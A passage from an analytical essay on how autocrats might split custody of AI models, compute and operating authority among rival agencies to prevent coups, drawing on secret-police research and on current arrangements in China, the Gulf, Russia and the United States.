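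Both countries' problems suggest that separate authorities slow military AI even when the leadership wants them to cooperate. They don't show how much harm deliberate division would do, because nobody set up these barriers to stop a coup. An autocrat would have more trouble removing barriers he had built himself for that purpose, since any agency that asked for another's data might look as if it were gathering power.

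### Secret police who compete

*Dictatorships and the coercive dilemma* (2017), a web page on political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens's book *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, describes a choice dictators face in organizing the agencies that watch and punish their own people. Protection against a coup calls for several agencies drawn from a narrow group the ruler trusts, while protection against popular unrest calls for one agency that recruits from the whole society. He can't have the best defense against both, so he has to decide which threat is worse.

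Greitens finds that fragmented and exclusive agencies are more violent because they know less. Each agency holds part of the intelligence and gains by hiding it from the others. Its agents have few contacts among the people they watch, so they punish whole groups because they can't identify the organizers. Agents may also try to be tougher than a rival agency. A unified and inclusive service can find opponents early and stop them with surveillance, threats and a few arrests.

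The book's main cases are the Philippines, Taiwan and South Korea, with shorter studies of Iraq, East Germany and Chile, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF scholarly roundtable. After Chiang Kai-shek unified control of Taiwan's overlapping security agencies in the 1950s, state violence declined. Ferdinand Marcos fragmented the Philippine agencies, and killings by the state rose in the later years of his rule. These opposite changes are better evidence than two countries changing in the same way would be, but a ruler who faces a growing rebellion might both reorganize his police and kill more people. Less violence also doesn't show that a unified police force is mild, because people who expect to be caught may never protest.

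With AI, poor intelligence could produce many more false accusations. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are organizing protests. A model given every agency's records finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. A model given only one agency's records finds 500 and wrongly flags 1%, or about 100,000. If police arrested everyone flagged, they would hold about 12 innocent people for each organizer in the first case and 200 in the second. The second list would waste more of the ruler's prison cells and anger more families, though the families would suffer far more than the ruler.

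Fragmentation probably reduces the police's performance more with AI than it did when they kept paper files. Clerks could compare only a few records by hand, so even a secret police service with every file would have missed most connections. A model can compare all of them. An agency that held all the records would therefore be much more useful to the ruler, but it would also be a much greater threat to him.

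### Russia's divided digital services

Some Russian examples are closer to computing. After the Soviet Union broke up, one agency, FAPSI, took over the KGB's work on codes, government communications and interception. Putin abolished FAPSI in March 2003 and gave much of its work to the FSB, the KGB's main successor. He gave secure government communications to the Federal Protective Service, which guards the president.

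FAPSI's chief had controlled both the president's communication channels and much of Russia's ability to listen to others. Dividing the agency's work removed one man who could have used both against the president. But the same reform gave the FSB the border guards, so it strengthened the FSB more than it divided power. It isn't clear whether Putin was thinking about coups at all, or whether the breakup made Russian codebreaking better or worse.

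Separate services can duplicate each other's work, as two Russian hacking groups appear to have done when they broke into the computers of the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the U.S. Democratic Party. In 2016, Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated, reported that one group had entered the network in the summer of 2015 and the other in April 2016. He saw no sign that they worked together or knew about each other, and they had separately stolen the same passwords. American officials later attributed the first group to Russia's foreign intelligence service and the second to its military intelligence. Russia denies involvement.

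The committee's staff noticed the intrusion in the same month that the second group arrived. The second group may therefore have exposed the first, which had stayed hidden for almost a year, though the timing doesn't prove it. Competition also gave Russia two chances of getting in, so the ruler might still have received the documents if one service had failed or been slow. This supports some duplication in intelligence work, where failure is common and a second attempt takes few resources.

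The Russian services could each hack the committee without the other's help, whereas the agencies in the reference case share one national model that none of them can run alone. Rivalry among these agencies would therefore be more likely than the Russian rivalry to leave a job undone, and less likely to produce two attempts at it.

### How the agencies would fight over a model

An agency's simplest way to obstruct a rival is to answer slowly. A security chief who is fighting the army over next year's budget could withhold a key, saying the request needs review. The ruler would find it hard to tell obstruction from caution, because he created the agency to be suspicious. He could set deadlines and demand a written reason for each refusal, but the agency would soon learn which reasons he accepted.

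Agencies that can't rely on one another will try to build their own models. If three agencies each train one on a third of the country's AI chips, each training run takes about three times as long or produces a smaller model. The country's best engineers are also split among the three agencies. Much of what they built would be worse than an open-weight model they could have downloaded.

The one advantage of duplicate models is that differences between the answers of the national model and an army model trained by different people might alert the ruler to a flaw or hidden loyalty in the national one. He could get most of this benefit more cheaply by paying for one smaller independent model and using it only to check the main one.

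The money wasted by hoarding chips is easier to calculate. Suppose each of three agencies needs 5,000 chips on an ordinary day and 15,000 in a crisis, and only one has a crisis at a time. A shared pool of 25,000 would cover every case. If each agency keeps enough for its own crisis, the country needs 45,000, and 30,000 of them sit idle on ordinary days. But the infrastructure agency would own the pool, and the others might prefer idle chips to asking it for help during a crisis. The ruler might agree with them, because a pool would let one agency deny chips to everyone else.

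The agencies would also blame one another after a failure. If the model sent fuel to the wrong depot, the army could blame faulty software, the infrastructure agency could blame vague instructions, and the secret police could say that nobody had tested such a case. Each would hold only some of the evidence. A shared record of every request and answer, which no agency could alter alone, would settle many of these disputes, but it would also let the secret police read the army's plans. A ruler who wanted the army to remain a match for the secret police might choose to accept some unexplained failures instead.

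Rivalry would also make people less honest about mistakes. An engineer who admits a fault gives the other agencies something to use against his chief, so he may repair it quietly or leave it unrepaired. This resembles the restrictions on information in Talmadge's worst practices, except that the agencies would impose them on themselves.

### Foreign war or palace coup

The ruler's willingness to accept these drawbacks should depend on whether he fears a coup more than defeat in war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that division cuts his yearly risk of losing power in a coup from 2% to 1%. Suppose it also makes his army less effective, so that if a war comes, the chance of a defeat that removes him rises from 20% to 30%. Division then lowers his total risk of losing power only if the yearly chance of war is below 10%.

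Real rulers seem to fear defeat less than this suggests. Sudduth reports research suggesting that leaders of coup-proofed regimes often survive a lost war, because they have already made themselves hard to punish. Coup-proofing may therefore help protect a ruler from the consequences of the military weakness it causes. If defeat were only half as likely to remove the ruler in the example, division would benefit him until the yearly chance of war reached 20%.

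Even a serious outside threat may not persuade a ruler to choose ability over loyalty. Paine argues that it does so only when the outsiders threaten everyone in the regime, including the army's officers. By the same logic, a ruler could more safely relax the controls on AI if an invader would execute his security chiefs than if the invader would hire them.

A long war may also reduce the risk of a coup, which division is meant to prevent. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that coup risk declines during enduring wars between states. They argue that war closes off many of the ways insiders plot and carry out coups. If so, an autocrat would need division least when it did the most harm. But rulers who feel safe may be the ones able to keep fighting, so the low coup risk may have come before the long war.

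The evidence on rebellion is less favorable to coup-proofing. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, found that among authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, heavily coup-proofed ones were considerably more likely than others to have a civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but no more likely when it was low. Powell's explanation is that a leader who fears a coup hesitates to send his best guard units away to fight rebels. Similarly, a ruler might keep his AI computing power busy watching his generals while a revolt grew in the provinces.

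An autocrat might also try to compensate for an army weakened by coup-proofing. Cameron Brown, Christopher Fariss and Blake McMahon argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that coup-proofed states seek alliances and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons for this reason, and Sudduth reports that global data from 1970 to 2001 support them. AI could serve the same purpose, since drones and planning software might let a ruler fight with fewer of the officers he distrusts. But dividing control of the AI would weaken this substitute too.

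Saddam's treatment of the Republican Guard suggests a compromise in which most of the state works under divided control and one trusted force gets a complete system. This might suit a ruler who faces both a foreign war and a plot, provided he chose the right force. The arrangement would be harder to reverse with AI than with troops. After the war Saddam could go back to promoting for loyalty and restricting training, and his army declined again. An autocrat who had given the force a readable copy of the model could not be sure of getting every copy back, and would have to wait for newer models to make them obsolete.

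## How governments divide control of AI today

No government appears to have divided control of one AI model among a security service, an infrastructure agency and an army. Governments do divide the power to license, inspect and punish the firms that build models, but this is a weaker division, because a plotter willing to break the law can act without a license but not without a key that a custodian withholds.

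The table simplifies who holds what in four places.

| Place | Weights | Compute | Operating authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The firms that train the models, or anyone once a firm publishes them | Cloud firms, state telephone companies and local governments | Firms, ministries, police and army, under rules from many regulators |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | American firms for the leading foreign models, local developers for the rest | State-backed companies with American partners | Local users, on terms negotiated with Washington |
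| Russia | Mainly Sberbank and Yandex | Largely the same firms | Firms and government agencies |
| United States | Private developers | Cloud companies and classified government networks | Government agencies and firms, under contract |

### Chinese firms and their models

Alibaba is custodian, compute controller and operator at once. It trains its Qwen models, owns one of China's largest cloud businesses and sells services built on the models. Smaller developers such as Moonshot rent much of their computing power.

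A ruler worried about coups might tolerate leaving AI models with Alibaba because the firm has no soldiers, but this gives him little protection against the agencies that do. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and the large firms have internal Communist Party committees. If the Ministry of State Security asked for a copy of Alibaba's best model, the firm would find it hard to refuse.

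The Chinese army may not need anyone's permission to use a capable AI model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutes linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama into a tool for processing military intelligence. Several Chinese models that anyone can download are now far better than that version of Llama.

Alibaba's decision to offer Qwen4-Max only as an online service moves China slightly closer to the reference case, since an agency that wants the model must now go through the firm. But Alibaba had a commercial reason to withhold the weights, because customers who can't download a model have to pay for access. It had kept earlier Max models closed long before the government proposed its latest controls on weights.

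### Many regulators under one party

China has no general AI law. The legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but there is no official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Regulators have instead issued separate rules, often jointly. Seven bodies, including the cyberspace, planning, industry and police authorities, signed the 2023 rules on chatbots and similar services. The industry ministry and the cyberspace office helped write ethics rules that require firms and universities to set up ethics review committees or hire outside ones (translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*).

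Each Chinese regulator can block something different. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot from the public, the Ministry of Commerce can stop a firm from sending technology abroad, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, can undo a foreign investment. None of these powers gives a regulator direct control of the model or the data center.

The regulators' lines of reporting also lead to Xi Jinping. He heads the party commission whose office is the Cyberspace Administration, as well as the party's national security commission. An autocrat who divided control of AI would want separate lines of reporting like these, but China has them for nearly every subject, including ones irrelevant to a coup, so they are weak evidence of why the state organized AI this way.

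In China, a security body has some influence over compute. ABS News Service's *China Localises AI Chips* (2026) reports that in May China included AI chips in its "secure and reliable" technology assessments for the first time. Buyers in the party, the government and central state-owned companies widely treat the approved list as their purchasing catalogue. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre, which foreign researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security, is one of the two centers that decide what goes on the list.

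If that link is right, the secret police help choose the chips that other agencies run their models on. In a divided system, they would be a natural choice to certify those chips' signing keys too. But the list is part of a program to replace Western products, and its approvals last three years. An agency that wanted continuing control over its rivals' machines would want to inspect them more often.

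### The October 2026 draft on exporting weights

China's most direct attempt to control model weights is Announcement 48, which the commerce and science ministries published on October 16, 2026. They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to a catalogue of technologies that firms may not export or may export only with a license. The ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licenses for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

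For large models, the controlled technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, the source code, the design of the network, and methods for training it or running it faster. A model falls under the rule if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It is among the world's leading models.

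According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the ministries say a model meets the last test if it places in the global top ten of a mainstream ranking. The ranking can measure overall performance, a specialized ability, usage, safety or training efficiency. Since rankings often disagree, a firm might not know whether its model qualifies.

No published Chinese model had reached the training threshold by October 20. Epoch AI estimates that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models had passed the size threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. ChinaTalk attributes the difference to a shortage of chips, which leads Chinese developers to build models that use only a small part of their network for each token. These models can be very large but need less computing to train than other models of their size. The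 size test covers them, though a developer could avoid it by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters.

A model can also fall under the rules because of its training data alone. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and require licenses for those trained on "important data". The Cyberspace Administration defines important data broadly as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

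Reports differ on how the tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the restricted models as ones trained on important data that also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the draft itself, reads the data test as independent, so a three-trillion-parameter model trained entirely on public web pages would need a license, and so would a much smaller one trained on sensitive hospital records.

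The ministries would make an exception for models if important data makes up at most 0.1% of the training material. The data must also not have substantially improved the country's core technical abilities in its field, the developer must have taken security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers. Much of the restriction would come from these other conditions, because a model could be trained on 20 trillion tokens, including 20 billion tokens of important data, and still meet the 0.1% limit. There is also an exception for important data that anyone can legally obtain.

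### Which transfers need a license

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints questions and answers in which China's Ministry of Commerce explains how it would treat different ways of supplying a model. The treatment would depend on whether restricted technology moves out of China.

| How a foreign customer gets the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a connection to the firm's servers | Outside the controls |
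| A small version that runs on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| The firm installs the full model in its own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic license |
| The firm publishes the weights | An export, with an automatic license |
| The firm installs the model on the customer's servers | An export that needs an ordinary license |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

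The ministry treats selling access to a model as safe because the firm keeps the weights. But a foreign competitor could still copy the model's abilities by distilling it. The ministry presumably accepts this risk because Chinese firms want foreign customers.

The automatic license for publishing weights is harder to reconcile with a fear of losing control of AI. The ministry describes approval as nearly immediate, and once a firm has published its weights, no official can recall them. But the firm still has to apply, so the state would know about each release. The ministry could also narrow the exception before it finishes the rules.

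The new catalogue was not in force at the time of the announcement. Comments were due by November 15, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the rules as a draft on November 17. However, an interim duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on October 16, according to The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The duty covers transfers already under way, and exporters have to decide for themselves whether they need to register. ChinaTalk reports that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with a duty like this, which gives officials a record of who is sending what abroad before they settle the rules.

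Licensing is less centralized than registration. Under the existing system, described in Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a firm applies to its province's commerce department before signing a contract, and science officials review the technology. If they approve, the firm signs and applies again for the license itself. Few firms with restricted technology have applied and received permission, and the decisions are not public. Provinces have also disagreed about whether a foreigner's purchase of shares counts as an export. If Beijing let the provinces license the best weights, they would be making more important decisions than most they handle now.

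### Whom the export rules restrain

The rules cover only transfers out of China, so if Alibaba gave the army a complete copy of its best model, the army would need no license. A ruler worried about his generals would have restricted domestic transfers instead, or at least restricted both. The ministries also propose to ban exports of AI agents designed for national defense and core government work, but the ban would not restrict which Chinese agencies could use them.

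The government's consultations also seem aimed at foreign buyers. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign downloads of weights with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to a Financial Times report relayed in 聯合新聞網's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制*. Officials wanted to keep Western companies from buying advanced technology and promising start-ups. Some firms objected that strict controls would slow them down, which may explain the exceptions in the draft.

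Announcement 48 requires firms to register a change from a Chinese to a foreign controller, so officials would no longer have to rely on investment reviews to catch one. They had in mind Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, for about $2 billion. The commerce ministry looked into that deal, and a security review led by the planning agency then reversed it.

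China has used the catalogue for economic leverage before. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the company sold its American business. In July 2025 it added battery manufacturing methods. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the state newspaper Global Times, analysts spoke of preventing an outflow of core technology.

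The commerce ministry also cited security, saying that AI tools for writing malicious code could help non-state actors and malicious entities break into infrastructure, defense and government systems. A government that feared its own secret police would be unlikely to admit it, so this explanation is weak evidence about whether fear of a coup motivated the rules. The scope of the rules is better evidence, because a government that privately feared insiders would have written rules that bind them.

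### The breakup of the Strategic Support Force

China's armed forces are a closer example of dividing a capability among organizations. At the end of 2015 Xi combined the military's space, cyber and electronic warfare units into the Strategic Support Force, then abolished it in April 2024. The Information Support Force now runs the military's networks, the Cyberspace Force conducts cyber operations, and the Aerospace Force operates satellites. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

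Breaking up the force removed a commander who oversaw everything the military used to see, communicate and hack. A plotter who wanted to blind the other services or cut their communications would now have to recruit more than one chief. The organization that runs the networks is also separate from the one trained to attack them, much as the reference case separates the machines from the keys.

Specialists on the Chinese military have also offered simpler explanations. The Strategic Support Force had added a layer of command between the top leadership and the units that did the work, and its space and cyber branches had never merged closely. Splitting them would have caused little disruption and given the commission more direct control. Dissatisfaction with the force's leaders may also have contributed, since its commander had disappeared from public view in 2023, while an anti-corruption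 campaign was removing senior officers.

These motives are hard to separate, since "more direct control" could mean faster orders in a war over Taiwan or closer supervision of generals whom Xi distrusts. The design fits the efficiency motive somewhat better, because the three forces have different jobs and couldn't easily do one another's. Rulers who counterbalance usually create forces that overlap, so that one can fight another. But removing a single powerful chief is also a familiar form of coup-proofing, and it doesn't require overlap.

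It is unclear from this case who controls the military's AI. The Information Support Force is probably responsible for the networks that carry a model's instructions, which would make it something like a compute controller for systems that depend on those networks. The services may still keep model weights on their own machines. If so, the 2024 reform added an organization between Xi's commanders and their data but did not take models away from any service.

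### Foreign models in Gulf data centers

In the United Arab Emirates, different parties own the model weights and the data centers. In 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a cluster in Abu Dhabi planned to reach one gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company, was to build it, and OpenAI and the American firm Oracle were to operate it. Under this plan, the Emirati side provides land, power and money, while the Americans keep custody of OpenAI's models.

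The US government controls the supply of chips. In 2024, after American pressure on G42 to remove Chinese equipment, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under an agreement with security assurances that the US and UAE governments backed. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

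The arrangement would hinder a plotter in Abu Dhabi. Soldiers who occupied the site would have the machines, but OpenAI could stop serving the model and might be able to erase its weights remotely. Most autocrats would want to avoid this dependence, though, because an American company or president could do the same to the ruler. The host could respond by cutting the power, which would stop the model for everyone.

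American fears of Chinese access explain these controls better than Emirati fears of a coup. The terms concern who may buy, see or move the chips, and do not assign parts of the system to rival Emirati agencies. Control on the Emirati side is unusually concentrated. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the chairman of G42, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain.

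A ruling family can rely on kinship, much like the "communities of trust" in Quinlivan's account of coup-proofing, where other rulers rely on rivalry between agencies. But if a brother turned against the ruler, he would already have the security service's trust and control of the computers.

The Gulf states are also developing their own models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published the weights of its Falcon models, so an Emirati agency with chips could run one without permission from OpenAI or the US government. It would be weaker than the models OpenAI runs, but a useful backup if OpenAI withdrew.

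### Russia's two main developers

Russia's best-known language models are GigaChat, made by the bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, made by the internet company Yandex. The Russian state owns just over half of Sberbank. Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024. Each company trains its own models and runs its own data centers, so no separate state body holds the weights or the machines.

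Russian law obliges communications companies to let the FSB intercept traffic, so the FSB could read what other agencies ask an online model, and the answers they get, without holding the model's weights. This would help the FSB watch its rivals and may reduce its need for the model itself. It could not run the model unless the firm operating it cooperated.

The competition between the two Russian developers began as a commercial rivalry between a bank and a search company, though it might look like counterbalancing. The Kremlin has divided control more deliberately elsewhere, such as by leaving the president's communications with his bodyguard service after it broke up FAPSI, the signals intelligence agency. Nothing comparable is publicly documented for AI, but Russia's military and intelligence services disclose so little about their systems that a secret arrangement could exist.

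The Kremlin may also have little control over model weights to divide, because Sberbank has published the weights of some GigaChat models and Russian agencies can download stronger foreign ones. Sanctions limit Russia's access to chips, so guarding chips would give the Kremlin more control than guarding weights.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, a custodian of AI models, Anthropic, and an operator, the Pentagon, have disagreed publicly over how the models may be used. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models were available on classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping restrictions that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

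On February 27, when the Pentagon's deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant mainly for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

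Government lawyers also claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. Anthropic replied that it had no such access to models already installed on the military's networks. If the company was right, it could refuse to supply a new version or sign a new contract, but it couldn't take back the version already in use.

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and find another supplier, since several firms had comparable models. In the reference case there is only one national model, so the army would find it harder to work without the security service's cooperation and would have more reason to seize the weights than to replace them. Anthropic could also go to court, whereas an autocrat's weights custodian would have to appeal to the ruler, who might have given the order.

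The executive branch used a different power, export controls, over the same company in June. On June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to models and access to them. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

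That order went further than China's October proposal in one way, because it covered people who only used the model, while the Chinese proposal would not restrict online access. Both governments treated foreigners as the danger. Neither measure dealt with misuse of the model by government officials, though the Pentagon dispute had raised that question three months earlier.

### Telling the motives apart

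Coup-proofing, fear of foreign leaks and ordinary bureaucracy can all produce several agencies with overlapping powers, so whom a rule restricts is a better clue to its motive than the number of agencies. A ruler afraid of a coup would keep usable copies of a model away from his own army and security service, even if this slowed them down. A government afraid of leaks would block transfers abroad but let its own agencies share. In an ordinary bureaucracy, each ministry would extend the powers it already had, and joint rules would multiply without anyone losing access to a model.

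On that test, Announcement 48 and the American terms in the Gulf are mainly about foreign leaks. China's many AI regulators look like ordinary bureaucracy, with each ministry handling the part of AI closest to its existing work. Coup-proofing is a reasonable explanation only for the breakup of the Strategic Support Force, and even there, simpler explanations work about as well. The Gulf families' choice of relatives to run AI companies probably reflects concern about loyalty, but this choice concentrates control.

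Public rules may not include the most important arrangements. China does not publish who may copy a model onto a military network, whether a political officer must approve the copying, or whether a unit outside the army holds the keys. These details would reveal whether a model has a custodian. China already uses political commissars to control the release of its warheads, and it could have a similar but secret rule for AI.

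The timing of new custody rules for military AI could also suggest whether they are meant to prevent a coup. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff, so Xi had reason to think about disloyal officers that year. If such rules followed soon after, leaked procurement notices or court records might eventually show it. A rule requiring the army to get a code from a party office before loading a model would be much stronger evidence of coup-proofing than any reorganization of ministries, especially if commanders had complained that it slowed them down.
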